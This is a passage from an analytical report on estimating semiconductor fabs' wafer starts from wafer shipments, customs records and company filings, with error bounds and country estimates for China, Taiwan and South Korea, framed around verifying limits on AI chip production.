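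SUMCO's account is similar but less specific. It delivered a record number of 300mm wafers in the second quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's summary. Some customers were still reducing their inventories, while others were adding to theirs because they were worried about supply. Quartr does not identify the second group as memory makers, but they are the most likely candidates, given Siltronic's report and the strong demand SUMCO saw for server storage drives, which use NAND.

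Siltronic's report also allows a rough estimate of how much inventories have affected shipments. In July the company expected demand for wafer area to grow by around 7% in 2026 before any inventory effects. According to SEMI's quarterly figures, shipments in the first nine months were 11.2% higher than a year earlier. If shipments had grown by 7%, in line with Siltronic's demand forecast, they would have been about 10,200 MSI instead of 10,604. The difference of about 400 MSI equals about 3.7 million 300mm wafers.

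That difference of 3.7 million wafers could have arisen without fabs adding to their stocks. If they had been running down their stocks in 2025 and then stopped, deliveries would have grown faster than starts. Siltronic may also have underestimated demand, since it made its forecast before a strong third quarter. Still, growth in shipments has probably overstated growth in starts this year, as it did in 2024.

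The latest news from wafer makers doesn't settle how much of the demand is precautionary. In the headline of a November release, Siltronic (2026) attributed its third-quarter volume growth to higher demand. Its sales rose 10.5% from the previous quarter, according to an analyst note, *Volumen überraschen positiv, Preisgestaltung bleibt das fehlende Puzzleteil* (2026). Schilling reports in *KI-Boom erreicht den Wafermarkt* that SUMCO's Taiwanese subsidiary is running at full capacity.

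Customers have a reason to stockpile wafers. GlobalWafers warned in August that tighter supply could raise spot prices in the second half of the year, Chen reported. Even a little stockpiling would distort the figures. If fabs added one week's use to their stocks over a 13-week quarter, deliveries would exceed use by 7.7%, more than the 5.1% rise in world shipments that Evertiq reported for the third quarter.

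The table gives the likely direction of the error in each phase. It leaves out the wafers that fabs use for tests and other purposes.

| Period | Deliveries compared with starts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | Too high | SUMCO's comparison of purchases with GDP, which is indirect; record stocks in 2023 |
| January to August 2023 | Too high, especially for memory | Rising inventory on SUMCO's charts while memory makers cut production |
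| September 2023 | Too low for that month | Suspended orders and a dip in inventory, reported by SUMCO |
| First half of 2024 | Too low | Customers "producing from wafer inventory" (SUMCO); falling stocks in August (SUMCO) |
| Third quarter of 2024 | About right in total, too low for many older fabs | Level inventory on a chart discussed at SUMCO's briefing |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | Too high, except at leading-edge fabs | Rising inventory in both logic and memory (SUMCO) |
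| 2025 | Probably slightly too low | Hashimoto's remarks in August; slow inventory reductions (WKZO) |
| 2026 | Probably too high for memory, too low for some older fabs | Precautionary stockpiling (Siltronic); some customers adding stock and others reducing it (Quartr) |

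## How wrong can an estimate of starts based on shipments be?

Suppose an outsider assumes that a fab started every wafer it received. Leaving aside test wafers and other uses for now, the estimate is wrong by exactly the change in the fab's stock of bare wafers:

Error as a share of deliveries = (closing inventory − opening inventory) ÷ deliveries during the period

A positive result means the estimate is too high. If deliveries are steady, the outsider can calculate the error without wafer counts by dividing the months of supply the fab added to its stock by the number of months in the period. Adding one month's supply causes an error of 33% over a quarter, 8% over a year and 3% over three years.

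An overestimate is a larger percentage of actual starts than of deliveries. If a fab receives 3 million wafers and stores 1 million of them, an estimate of 3 million starts is 1 million too high, which is 33% of deliveries but 50% of the 2 million wafers the fab started.

The error is smaller over longer periods because total deliveries keep growing, while storage space and the cost of unused wafers limit how large stocks can get. Remarks at SUMCO's briefings suggest that chip makers raised their stocks from between two weeks' and a month's supply to about two months' supply over 2020–2022. If so, deliveries overstated use by only 3–4% over those three years. The same increase in one year would have caused an error of 8–13%.

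### Upper and lower bounds

Even without knowing how the stock changed, an outsider can set limits on the number of starts:

Most starts possible = opening inventory + deliveries

Fewest starts possible = opening inventory + deliveries − largest possible closing inventory − largest possible use for other purposes

Suppose a country's fabs receive 1 million wafers a month, begin with 2 million in stock, and can store at most 6 million. That maximum is six months' supply, about the most that SUMCO's chairman, Hashimoto, reported for any customer in 2024. The table again leaves out other uses.

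| Period | Deliveries (million) | Most starts possible (million) | Fewest starts possible (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3 | 5 (67% above deliveries) | 0 |
| One year | 12 | 14 (17% above) | 8 (33% below) |
| Three years | 36 | 38 (6% above) | 32 (11% below) |

Capacity can lower the maximum further. To start 5 million wafers in a quarter, these fabs would need a capacity of nearly 1.7 million a month. If they could start only 1.2 million a month, the maximum for the quarter would be 3.6 million. They would take ten months to use up their stock at that rate, so over longer periods the supply of wafers would limit starts more than capacity would.

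The upper bound holds whatever the terms of the supply contracts. A take-or-pay clause or a deferral can change when wafers arrive, but a fab can't start a wafer it doesn't have. The outsider does need a complete count of deliveries, including wafers from small makers and any bought from other chip makers, and a reliable ceiling on the opening inventory. If the fabs began with 3 million wafers instead of the assumed 2 million, the calculated maximum would be 1 million too low, however long the period.

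The upper bound should also include test wafers, since a fab could have made chips on wafers it said were for tests. The true maximum would be lower if some test wafers are not good enough for advanced chips, which may be the case.

A verifier can use the upper bound to reject a claim of high output. With complete delivery records and a ceiling on the opening stock, the verifier could rule out another government's allegation that the fabs had secretly started 45 million wafers in three years. The verifier could also confirm that the country had kept to a limit of 40 million over the three years, but not that it had kept to a limit of 4 million in a particular quarter, because the fabs could have started up to 5 million then.

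However, the verifier cannot use the upper bound to show that a fab is idle, because the fab could be running on stored wafers. The upper bound also cannot establish that a fab is busy, because the fabs in the example could have stored a whole quarter's deliveries and started nothing. To rule that out, the verifier needs the lower bound, which requires a limit on the closing inventory, perhaps from a physical count.

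### Errors that don't come from inventory

Test wafers are probably the largest of the other errors for many fabs. An older article in Semiconductor Digest reports that fabs used anywhere from one test wafer for every six product wafers to three for every product wafer, and that they typically reclaimed 25–30% of the test wafers. New test wafers would then make up 10–11% of deliveries at the low end and nearly 70% at the high end. Based on SEMI's and SICAS's figures for 2006, production starts did not account for 21–37% of world shipments, which is within this range.

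A verifier with production records for a fab could measure the share of its new wafers used for testing and deduct it, but that share can change. Suppose a fab starts 100,000 product wafers a month and uses 50,000 test wafers, of which 30% are reclaimed. It buys 135,000 new wafers. If it raises the reclaimed share to 70%, the figure Semiconductor Digest gives for the best chip makers, it needs only 115,000, so deliveries fall by about 15% with no change in production. The mix of new and reclaimed wafers may also vary with the business cycle, since Chamness's *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Forecast* reports that the market for reclaimed wafers grows in upturns.

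Wafers in transit cause a smaller error. If SEMI counts wafers when they leave the maker and delivery takes a month, which is on the long side, a quarter's shipments exceed its arrivals by 1.6% when shipments grow 5% from the previous quarter. When they grow 15%, roughly the jump in the second quarter of 2025, the error is about 4%. When shipments fall, arrivals exceed shipments.

Suppliers missing from the shipment count make the estimate too low, unlike test wafers, which make it too high, so actual starts could exceed the upper bound. The contract manufacturer Jabil, in *Undersupply of Silicon Wafers Will Continue into 2023*, put the share of wafer makers outside the top five at less than 10%. Siltronic's estimate implies about 25%, but some of those makers may report to SEMI. Hashimoto's figure for Chinese wafer makers is about 1 million wafers a month. If all of those were 300mm wafers,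 and the 7.6 million a month that an analyst gave for the 300mm market in autumn 2024 excluded them, the count would have missed 12% of deliveries.

Even statistics for the same market can disagree. The research firm Gartner put wafer demand in 2009 at 6,480 MSI, almost 23% less than in 2008, according to WACKER's *General Sector-Specific Conditions*. SEMI reported 6,707 MSI, a fall of less than 18%. The totals differ by only 3%, but the two rates of decline would have given an analyst quite different views of the slump.

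Another error comes from converting area into wafers. If all the area is counted as 300mm wafers, SEMI's totals equal 8.6 million wafers a month in early 2024 and 9.8 million in the third quarter. An analyst at a SUMCO briefing put the actual number of 300mm wafers at 6.4 million and 7.6 million. The conversion overstated the number of 300mm wafers by 35% in early 2024 and 29% in the third quarter. Applying the 74% share that 300mm wafers had in early 2024 to the third-quarter total would have given a figure about 5% too low, because the share had risen to 78%.

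Growth rates have the same problem. In the first quarter of 2025, total area grew by 2.2% year on year, while 300mm shipments grew by 6%. Growth also differs by wafer type. Deliveries of 300mm polished wafers fell by 13% in 2023, while those of 300mm epitaxial wafers fell by only 5%, according to SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Fall in 2023*. Applying the 14% fall in total area to 300mm epitaxial wafers would have given an estimate about 10% too low.

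| Source of error | Size | Effect on estimated starts | Can calibration remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month's change in customer inventory | 33% of deliveries in a quarter, 8% in a year, 3% in three years (from the formula) | Either direction | No, but it shrinks over longer periods |
| Wafers not used for production | 10–11% of deliveries at the low end (Semiconductor Digest); 21–37% worldwide in 2006 | Too high | Mostly, if the fab's use of test wafers is stable |
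| One month in transit (assumed) | 1.6% in a quarter with 5% growth; 4% with 15% growth | Too high when shipments grow, too low when they fall | No, but it largely cancels over a cycle |
| Suppliers missing from the count | Up to 10% or so (Jabil); 12% of 300mm wafers on Hashimoto's figure | Too low | Only while their market share is stable |
| Treating all area as 300mm | 29–35% in 2024 | Too high for 300mm | Mostly, but about 5% remained after half a year |

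Over long periods, errors that don't cancel out matter more than changes in inventory. Suppose a verifier deducts 15% for non-production wafers, but the true share could be 10% or 20%. The estimate could then be off by 5% of deliveries in either direction, however long the period. If inventory could rise or fall by one month's supply, it would be the larger source of error only for periods shorter than 20 months.

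The two uncertainties add up to 38% of deliveries over a quarter, 13% over a year and 8% over three years. Treating them as independent would give smaller combined figures of about 34%, 10% and 6%. The simple sums are safer for verification because a government that wanted to hide production could run down its stock and cut its use of test wafers at the same time.

### A test in the slump of 2009

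The SICAS survey can be used to test shipments against reported starts in a severe slump. Semiconductor Digest's *SICAS* (2008) gives 2.117 million starts a week in 200mm equivalents for the first quarter of 2008, when fabs were running at about 90% of capacity. A year later, the survey's 27 members were using only 55.6% of their capacity of 2.183 million wafers a week, according to *SICAS* (2009). That is 1.214 million starts a week, a fall of 43%.

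Shipments fell much further, by 57% from 2,163 MSI to 940 MSI (De Maesschalck, *Wafer shipments fell of a cliff in Q1 2009*, 2009). In the second quarter of 2009 they rebounded by 79% to 1,686 MSI (Silicon Semiconductor, *Silicon output increases*, 2009), while starts rose by only 33%.

Suppose an analyst calibrates the method on the first quarter of 2008, when starts accounted for 62% of the area shipped, and so multiplies later shipments by 0.62. The next table compares the results with the starts chip makers reported. Starts for early 2010 are approximate because they come from growth rates in Semiconductor Digest's *SICAS* (2010). The shipment figure for that quarter is from Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMI reports increase wafer shipments* (2010).

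| Quarter | Shipments (MSI) | Reported starts (MSI) | Starts as a share of shipments | Error in estimated starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2006 | 1,966 | 1,085 | 55% | +12% |
| Q1 2008 | 2,163 | 1,340 | 62% | 0 (calibration) |
| Q1 2009 | 940 | 768 | 82% | −24% |
| Q2 2009 | 1,686 | 1,021 | 61% | +2% |
| Q1 2010 | 2,214 | about 1,240 | about 56% | about +10% |

The analyst would have got the direction and timing of the slump right, but would have thought that fabs had cut their starts by well over half. The estimate was most likely wrong because fabs were using up stored wafers. At the 2008 ratio, they would have needed about 1,240 MSI of deliveries to support the starts they reported, and they received 300 MSI less. That is only about three weeks' supply, but using it up in a single quarter made the estimate 24% too low.

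Fabs may also have bought fewer new test wafers to save money. Changes in the survey's coverage could account for some of the other errors in the table, such as the 12% error in 2006. SICAS also revised its own figures. Circuits Assembly's *Q1 Semi Capacity Utilization Plunges* gave utilization in the first quarter of 2009 as 58%, which SICAS later lowered to 55.6%.

Estimating starts over a longer period would have reduced the error. For the first two quarters of 2009 combined, the estimate is 9% too low. The calibration period also matters. An analyst who had used the ratio from 2006 would have underestimated starts in early 2009 by about a third.

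Fabs also recovered at different rates. SICAS's figures imply that foundries raised their starts by about 62% from the first quarter of 2009 to the second, compared with 24% for all 300mm lines. Even a correct estimate of total world starts would therefore have been a poor guide to starts in either group.

The timing was slightly worse in the more recent slump. SEMI's shipment total bottomed out in the first quarter of 2024, but the chairman of its wafer group said utilization at some fabs had done so a quarter earlier (SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments Dip 5% in Q1 2024* (2024)). An analyst watching only shipments would have thought those fabs were still slowing down when they had begun to recover.

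### Models that link wafers to demand

There seems to be no published statistical model that estimates starts from shipments, and there has been no public count of starts to test one against since SICAS closed. Economists have mostly forecast shipments instead, using demand for electronics or the wider economy.

The best-documented example is economist Duncan Meldrum's Econometric Semiconductor Forecast, which predicts SEMI's quarterly total from global investment and consumer spending, US technology spending, PC and smartphone sales, and other data. In *The ESF Model*, Meldrum (2018) reported that 23 forecasts made since late 2012 had an average absolute error of 2.4% one quarter ahead and 2.6% eight quarters ahead. An early test had given 1.3% for one quarter ahead, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Linx*.

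These errors are small, but the forecasts cover a period that was easy to forecast. According to Meldrum, the standard deviation of quarterly changes in shipments was about 12% over 1995–2018, but that includes the crash and rebound of 2009, before the forecasts began. Meldrum also adjusts the forecasts by judgment, so their accuracy isn't due to the equations alone. The errors are labeled "cumulative", which suggests that forecasts that were too high in some quarters partly offset ones that were too low in others.

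For comparison, predicting that each quarter's shipments would equal the previous quarter's would have given an average error of 4.5% from 2020 to the third quarter of 2026, based on SEMI's figures.

SEMI now sells the model's forecasts and says they capture 98% of the long-run variation in the industry's growth. SEMI calls the forecast quantity "silicon processed", but the underlying data are shipments. A model fitted to shipments also reflects any stockpiling, so it can predict deliveries well and still be wrong about starts.

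SEMI's annual forecasts have been much less accurate at turning points. Each forecast in this table dates from the autumn before the year it covers. The forecasts come from SEMI's *Wafer Shipments Forecast Set New Highs Through 2021* (2018), *Global Silicon Wafer Shipments Forecast* (2020) and *Global Silicon Wafer Shipments to Remain Soft in 2024* (2024), and from Semiconductor Digest (2022).

| Year | Forecast (MSI) | Actual (MSI) | Error |
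|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13,090 | 11,677 | +12% |
| 2021 | 12,554 | 14,017 | −10% |
| 2023 | 14,600 | 12,602 | +16% |
| 2025 | 13,328 | 12,973 | +3% |

The forecast was too low for 2021, when customers were stockpiling, and too high for 2023, when many had more wafers than they needed. SEMI may have misjudged chip demand as well as inventories, and the totals don't show how much each contributed to the errors.

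The research firm Omdia also estimates wafers from demand, by converting chip revenue into silicon area. Its *Semiconductor Silicon Demand Forecast Tool* describes a correction made after the firm found that prices of simple, single-function components had fallen further than it had assumed, so the same revenue represented more silicon. The correction raised total area by 1.3–1.6% and the area for cars and industrial equipment by 3–4%. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the prices it assumes, and prices can change quickly.

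Academic models of the chip cycle mostly deal with sales. *Forecasting the Global Electronics Cycle with Leading Indicators* uses measures of expectations, investment, orders, inventories and prices to predict world chip sales. *Semiconductor industry cycles* compares many methods of forecasting the chip market and finds that Bayesian models, which combine the data with prior assumptions, do best. Neither result is an estimate of wafer starts.

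SEMI's *2025 Silicon Wafer Market* (2025) compares wafer shipments with the ratio of raw-material inventories to sales at the three largest memory makers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. SEMI found a strong inverse relationship, with shipments typically growing faster when the ratio was falling. After the pandemic, the ratio reached five times its historical average.

Memory makers did not necessarily hold five times as many wafers, because raw materials include other supplies and the ratio also rises when sales fall. SEMI did not publish figures for the strength of the relationship, so outsiders cannot use it to correct an estimate of starts. In the same analysis, SEMI's main scenario was for shipments to grow by 5.1% in 2025 and 5.4% in 2026. Actual growth was 5.8% in 2025 but 11.2% in the first nine months of 2026, about twice the forecast for the full year.

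## Can wafer deliveries show how busy one country's fabs are?

To estimate wafer starts in one country, an outsider has to know where each wafer went. If a Japanese maker sends 100,000 wafers to Taiwan instead of China, world shipments stay the same, but Chinese fabs have 100,000 fewer wafers to start. The free statistics from SEMI give only world totals, so an outsider has to work out national deliveries from other figures:

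Deliveries to a country's fabs = imports + domestic makers' sales − exports

Customs records cover imports and exports, and company filings cover part of domestic sales. An estimate built from these sources needs the same corrections for inventory and test wafers as a worldwide one.

### What the customs codes cover

Most countries classify traded goods under a shared system of six-digit codes. Bare wafers come under heading 3818, which covers chemical elements doped for use in electronics and cut into discs or wafers. Doping means adding traces of another element to control how well the material conducts. The heading also includes other chip materials, such as gallium arsenide and silicon carbide, and the doped silicon wafers used in solar cells.

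World trade under the heading was $20.9 billion in 2023, according to OEC's *Chemical element/compound wafers doped for electronic*. Wafer makers' worldwide revenue from chip wafers was $12.3 billion that year, including wafers that never crossed a border. At least $8.6 billion of the trade must have been in other goods, or in wafers that crossed more than one border.

Solar wafers probably make up most of China's exports, which OEC ranks as the largest of any country at $7.0 billion, compared with Japan's $5.0 billion. The exporters listed in TradeInt's *China Export Data for Doped Semiconductor Wafers Under HS Code 381800* (2026) include solar companies. Five companies from outside China shipped about 80% of the world's 300mm wafers in 2024, according to 华金证券's *西安奕材（688783.SH）新股覆盖研究* (2025), a Chinese broker's research note.

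Countries can add their own subdivisions, but few help isolate 300mm chip wafers. The United States has separate codes for gallium arsenide, polycrystalline silicon and silicon carbide, and puts everything else under "Other" (HTSHub's *Harmonized Tariff Schedule* (2025)). The EU has a code for doped silicon, but it also covers cylinders and rods, according to AllThatStats' *CN3818*, so a crystal sent to another plant for slicing can be counted with finished wafers. Japan separates silicon from other materials but not chip wafers from solar wafers.

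China has the most useful codes. Until the end of 2025, they divided silicon wafers only by diameter (HTSHub's *2025 China HS CODE* (2025)). From January 2026, they also divide them by thickness, at 220 microns, according to an annex to the tariff plan from the government's tariff commission (国务院关税税则委员会, 2025). Solar wafers are normally thinner than that, while a standard 300mm chip wafer is 775 microns thick. The table shows the codes for the thicker wafers, from HTSHub.

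| Chinese code for wafers thicker than 220 microns | Diameter | Standard chip wafers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3818.0012 | 7.5 to 15.24cm | 100mm and 150mm |
| 3818.0014.10 | Over 15.24cm, under 20.32cm | 200mm |
| 3818.0014.20 | 20.32cm to under 30.48cm | 300mm |
| 3818.0014.90 | Other | None in common use |

The limits are exact centimetre conversions of 6, 8 and 12 inches. An "8-inch" wafer measures 200mm, so it falls just below the 20.32cm limit. An importer who converted 8 inches literally would put the wafer in the same code as 300mm wafers.

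Chinese customs declarations must also state the product's purpose and whether it has separate conductive regions, according to the logistics site JCtrans. The declared purpose might distinguish test wafers from production wafers. Outsiders can't normally see individual declarations, but a government could give them to a verifier.

### Converting weight and value into wafers

China's codes call for both the weight and the number of wafers. Japan records silicon wafers by weight alone, which is a good measure of area. A 300mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, and a 200mm wafer, which is slightly thinner, weighs about 53 grams. A kilogram of wafers therefore has an area of about 860 square inches if they are 300mm, or 920 square inches if they are 200mm. If Japan exported 1,000 tonnes of chip wafers to a country, their area would be 860–920 MSI, whatever the mix of the two sizes.

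Solar wafers would distort this calculation because they have several times the area per kilogram of chip wafers. Unsliced crystal would also distort it because sawing turns some of the silicon into dust.

When a country records both weight and number, an analyst can also estimate the mix of sizes. China's public trade data normally stop at eight digits, which combines 200mm and 300mm wafers in code 3818.0014. Suppose the wafers under that code weigh 109 grams on average. The share of 300mm wafers is then:

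(109 − 53) ÷ (128 − 53) = 75%

Import value is a much weaker basis for an estimate. China's imports under the whole heading were worth $3.89 billion in 2025, according to TradeInt's *China Import Data for Doped Semiconductor Wafers Under HS Code 381800* (2026). At that year's industry average price of about $96 per 300mm wafer, this would buy 40 million wafers, or 3.4 million a month. But the total also includes smaller wafers and other materials, and the companies in TradeInt's import records include an Indian solar manufacturer.

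### Comparing exporters' and importers' records

Each international sale should appear in both the exporting country's records and the importing country's. Comparing the two sets of records can reveal missing wafers, but they often differ even when no wafers are missing.

Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. Suppose a Japanese maker sells 100,000 wafers to a trading house in Hong Kong, which sells them to a fab in Shanghai. Japan may record an export to Hong Kong, while China records an import from Japan. A verifier who checked only Japan's exports to China would then miss the sale, and one who added together China's imports from Japan and Hong Kong's exports to China could count it twice.

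Companies can also store wafers in bonded zones before formally importing them. A wafer may enter China's trade statistics when it reaches the zone, months before a fab takes it out. The owner may also send it on to another country, so a verifier has to subtract re-exports. Re-imports, which are goods that leave a country and come back, are probably a minor problem. China re-imported $22 million of goods under this heading in 2019, more than any other country, according to *China - Re-Import of Chemical Elements Doped for Use in Electronics*. That is under 1% of its imports in 2023.

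Hashimoto told analysts that delays at sea can also move ¥1–2 billion of SUMCO's sales from one quarter to another (Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025)). That is only 1–2% of SUMCO's quarterly sales, but it could be a much larger share of one month's deliveries to one country.

Japan's records matter most because SUMCO and Shin-Etsu are based there. According to TrendEconomy's *World Merchandise Exports and Imports by Commodity (HS)*, they show $1.6 billion of exports to "Other Asia, nes", which usually means Taiwan in UN trade data, and $532 million to the United States. China's records show $926 million of imports from Japan in 2024 (Trading Economics' *China Imports from Japan of Miscellaneous chemical products* (2026)). At that year's average price, this would be about 9 million 300mm wafers, or 750,000 a month.

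A verifier could check that figure against the weight of Japan's exports to China and to regional trading hubs such as Hong Kong and Singapore. They would also have to allow for trade in the other direction. Japan imported $273 million of goods from China under the heading in 2023, according to Trading Economics' *Japan Imports from China of Miscellaneous chemical products*.

Even a perfect match would miss any wafers that China's own wafer makers supply to its fabs, because customs records cover only wafers that cross a border.

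### How many wafers do Chinese makers sell?

China's two largest makers of 300mm wafers are probably NSIG, based in Shanghai, and Eswin, based in Xi'an. NSIG could make 1 million 300mm wafers a month by the end of June 2026 and expected to reach 1.2 million by the end of the year, according to its half-year report (上海硅产业集团, *2026 年半年度报告*, 2026). Its monthly capacity was 650,000 in 2024 and 850,000 in 2025, according to its auditor's reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (立信会计师事务所, *关于上海硅产业集团股份有限公司2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复*, 2026).

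NSIG's half-year results show that its sales volume of 300mm wafers rose by more than 90% from a year earlier and its revenue from them rose by 57%, so its average revenue per 300mm wafer must have fallen by about 17%. The results do not include the number of wafers sold.

One way to estimate NSIG's volume is to divide its revenue by a competitor's average price. Lion Microelectronics sold 1.124 million 300mm wafers for 613 million yuan in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *China's 12-Inch Silicon Wafers Hit the Accelerator* (2026). Its average price was 545 yuan per wafer, with epitaxial wafers at about 795 yuan and polished wafers at about 333 yuan. NSIG's 300mm subsidiary had revenue of 1.66 billion yuan in the same period, which would be about 510,000 wafers a month at Lion's average price.

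NSIG probably sold more than that, because it sells more polished wafers than epitaxial ones and many of its wafers are cheaper test wafers. It plans to raise the share of production wafers to 80–85% within one or two years. Its capacity averaged about 900,000 wafers a month in the half-year, which is a reasonable upper limit on its sales unless it also sold many wafers from stock.

Eswin has reported producing and selling over 1 million 300mm wafers a month, according to TrendForce, though this may describe its best recent months rather than its average. Other makers' output is harder to estimate. For example, two Zhongxin Wafer plants had combined revenue of nearly 500 million yuan in the half-year, but this included 200mm wafers.

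| Maker | Published information | Estimated 300mm sales per month |
|---|---|---|
| NSIG | Revenue and capacity | 0.5–0.9 million |
| Eswin | Over 1 million a month | 0.9–1.1 million |
| Lion | 1.124 million in six months | 0.19 million |
| Others | Partial revenue | 0.1–0.5 million (assumed) |
| Total | | 1.7–2.7 million |

Chinese makers' sales have therefore probably risen a lot since 2024, when Hashimoto estimated them at around 1 million wafers a month. His figure looks reasonable. Eswin's revenue that year was 2.12 billion yuan, and NSIG's revenue from 300mm wafers was about 2.1 billion. Together, those amounts would buy between 650,000 and 1.1 million wafers a month at Lion's 2026 prices.

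If SEMI's totals leave out all of these makers, the true total for the second quarter of 2026 would be 16–25% higher than the 3,573 MSI that SEMI reported. The makers' sales of 1.7–2.7 million wafers a month amount to 560–890 MSI a quarter.

The world total can also become less accurate when production moves to China. Hashimoto told analysts in November 2025 that China was making many of the older types of chip it used to import, which had reduced his customers' need for wafers. If a Taiwanese fab using Japanese wafers loses an order to a Chinese fab using Chinese wafers, world wafer starts stay the same but reported shipments fall.

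The figures in company filings don't match national borders either. NSIG owns Okmetic, so its group figures for smaller wafers include production in Finland. NSIG also names TSMC and UMC among its international customers, but both have fabs in mainland China, so wafers sold to them may never leave the country.

### A range for China's wafer starts

SEMI expects fabs in mainland China to have capacity for 3.21 million 300mm wafers a month in 2026, about a third of the world total, according to NSIG's reply to the stock exchange. Chinese-owned companies, including the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT, account for about 2.5 million of that. Foreign-owned fabs make up the other 700,000 or so.

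Foreign companies' share of chip-making capacity in China seems to have shrunk. In an article from around 2020, SEMI put Chinese companies' share of all capacity in the country at 57%. They now have 78% of 300mm capacity, although the two figures cover different wafer sizes. The article named Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel, TSMC and UMC as the foreign owners. An agreement limiting production on Chinese territory would cover their fabs, but one limiting Chinese companies might not. Customs statistics combine deliveries to Chinese-owned and foreign-owned fabs.

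SMIC and Hua Hong publish utilization rates every quarter, but these cover only part of China's capacity. SMIC's rate also combines its 200mm and 300mm lines.

The next table estimates starts from deliveries instead. The import figures are for 2024–2025 and the domestic sales figures are for the first half of 2026, so the table gives a rough recent rate rather than a precise total for one year. The low case for imports counts only Japan's $926 million and the $509 million from Taiwan in TrendEconomy's data, and assumes that 60% of this was for 300mm silicon wafers. The high case counts all $3.89 billion of imports and assumes that 75% was for these wafers.

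| Million 300mm wafers a month | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Domestic makers' sales | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Exports by domestic makers (assumed) | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Deliveries to fabs in China | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Test wafers and other uses (35% or 10%) | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| One month's supply added to or taken from stock over a year | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Production starts | 1.1 | 5.0 |

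This gives a range of about 13 million to 60 million wafer starts over a year. The upper end is impossible if SEMI's capacity figure is right, because fabs with a capacity of 3.21 million wafers a month can start at most 38.5 million a year. Databases probably undercount Chinese capacity, though, and if the true figure were 10% higher, the limit would be 42 million.

The low case is also doubtful. Foreign-owned fabs alone could use 700,000 wafers a month, which is all of the imports in that case. Chinese-owned fabs would then have to rely entirely on Chinese wafers. But NSIG says China is still short of domestic high-end wafers and some special types, so Chinese-owned fabs presumably import some.

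Imports are the largest source of uncertainty, accounting for 1.8 million of the 3.1 million gap between the low and high cases for deliveries. Domestic sales account for 1 million and exports for 300,000. A rise or fall in stock of one month's supply adds about 600,000 to the uncertainty in starts.

Better records could remove most of a verifier's uncertainty about imports. If China's new customs codes gave the number of imported 300mm wafers to within 100,000 a month, the gap in deliveries would shrink from 3.1 million to 1.5 million. Domestic sales would then be the largest uncertainty, and China's wafer makers could remove most of it by reporting how many wafers they sold to fabs in the country.

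Without those records, capacity gives a narrower estimate than deliveries do. If fabs in China used 75–100% of the capacity SEMI expected, they would start 29–39 million wafers a year. The midpoint of the range for deliveries, less 20% for tests and other uses, gives 34 million, which falls between those figures. But deliveries would also have been consistent with fabs running at half capacity, so they are weak evidence that the fabs are busy. A 20% cut in starts, about 600,000 wafers a month, would be easy to miss in the delivery figures.

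### Have Chinese fabs stockpiled bare wafers?

A country that expected foreign governments to cut off its wafer supply would have a reason to stockpile wafers. News that Chinese companies have stockpiled chip-making machines or finished chips is weak evidence that they have also stockpiled bare wafers, which they can increasingly buy at home.

The growth in imports is the main sign that Chinese-owned fabs might have stockpiled wafers. China imported $2.48 billion of goods under heading 3818 in 2023, according to OEC's *Disc Chemicals for Electronics*, and TradeInt's figure for 2025 is 57% higher. Six months' supply for these fabs at full capacity would be 15 million wafers, costing about $1.4 billion at 2025's average price. Annual imports rose by about the same amount, so the fabs could in theory have bought that stockpile in a single year.

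The increase has other possible explanations. China was adding fabs, 2023 was a weak year for wafer sales worldwide, and the heading includes many goods besides 300mm silicon. The two totals also come from different compilers, who may have treated the records differently.

NSIG's account suggests that chip makers were reducing their wafer stocks. It told the stock exchange that customers had cut their safety stocks from over 90 days' use in the boom to 45–60 days, and were placing only monthly or quarterly orders. However, it was explaining weak orders at its subsidiaries for 200mm and smaller wafers, so this may not apply to 300mm wafers. NSIG also had a reason to blame customers' inventories for its losses, because it was defending its accounts to the exchange.

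Prices are weak evidence that fabs weren't stockpiling Chinese wafers. NSIG sold 26% more 300mm wafers in 2025, but its average price for them fell by 9% and it sold them at a loss. Heavy stockpiling would normally have supported prices, although competition between Chinese makers could have pushed them down anyway. A fab worried about export controls would also be more likely to stockpile the high-end foreign wafers that it can't replace, and NSIG's prices wouldn't reveal that.

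SUMCO's reports of high customer inventories don't answer the question either, because the company sees little of the Chinese market. Hashimoto blamed the surplus at makers of older logic chips partly on competition from China, which suggests the unused wafers are at fabs outside China.

There is no good public evidence of a large stockpile of bare wafers in China, but a stockpile of several months' supply could exist without showing clearly in these figures. A state could also build one from domestic wafers, which would not appear in trade statistics.

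### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan is easier to assess because outsiders can check the result another way. It imported $3.17 billion of goods under heading 3818 in 2023 and exported $1.58 billion, according to OEC. The $1.59 billion difference would buy about 15 million 300mm wafers at that year's average price, or 1.2 million a month. Failing to subtract exports would double the estimate. An analyst would also need to add the output of wafer plants in Taiwan, such as those of GlobalWafers and Formosa Sumco.

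The estimate for Taiwan has many of the same weaknesses as China's, including the mixture of materials under the heading. But TSMC and UMC publish how many finished wafers they deliver, so an analyst can subtract the output of their fabs abroad and compare the rest with the estimate from a few months earlier. If wafer deliveries to Taiwan rose by 20% and the foundries' output didn't rise afterwards, stockpiling would be one obvious explanation.

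South Korea falls between the two. Its wafer imports of $2.12 billion exceed its exports of $1.09 billion by about $1 billion, or 800,000 wafers a month. Its main wafer maker, SK Siltron, is not publicly traded, and its main chip makers, Samsung and SK hynix, don't regularly publish counts of finished wafers, unlike TSMC and UMC. An analyst would know roughly how much silicon South Korea had bought abroad, but would have no comparable output figures to check whether its fabs had used it.

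## Can wafer deliveries show how many AI chips a country makes?

An AI agreement would probably limit AI processors, not chips in general. A 300mm wafer holds dozens of even the largest processors, so a country can make large numbers of them from a small share of the silicon its fabs receive.

### Wafers for a million processors

A die is the rectangle of silicon that becomes one chip. The largest AI processors have dies of about 800 square millimetres, close to the most that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A 300mm wafer has 88 times that area, but rectangles don't fill a circle. A common approximation allows for the waste at the edge, where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of the die:

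Dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A) = 88.4 − 23.6 = about 65

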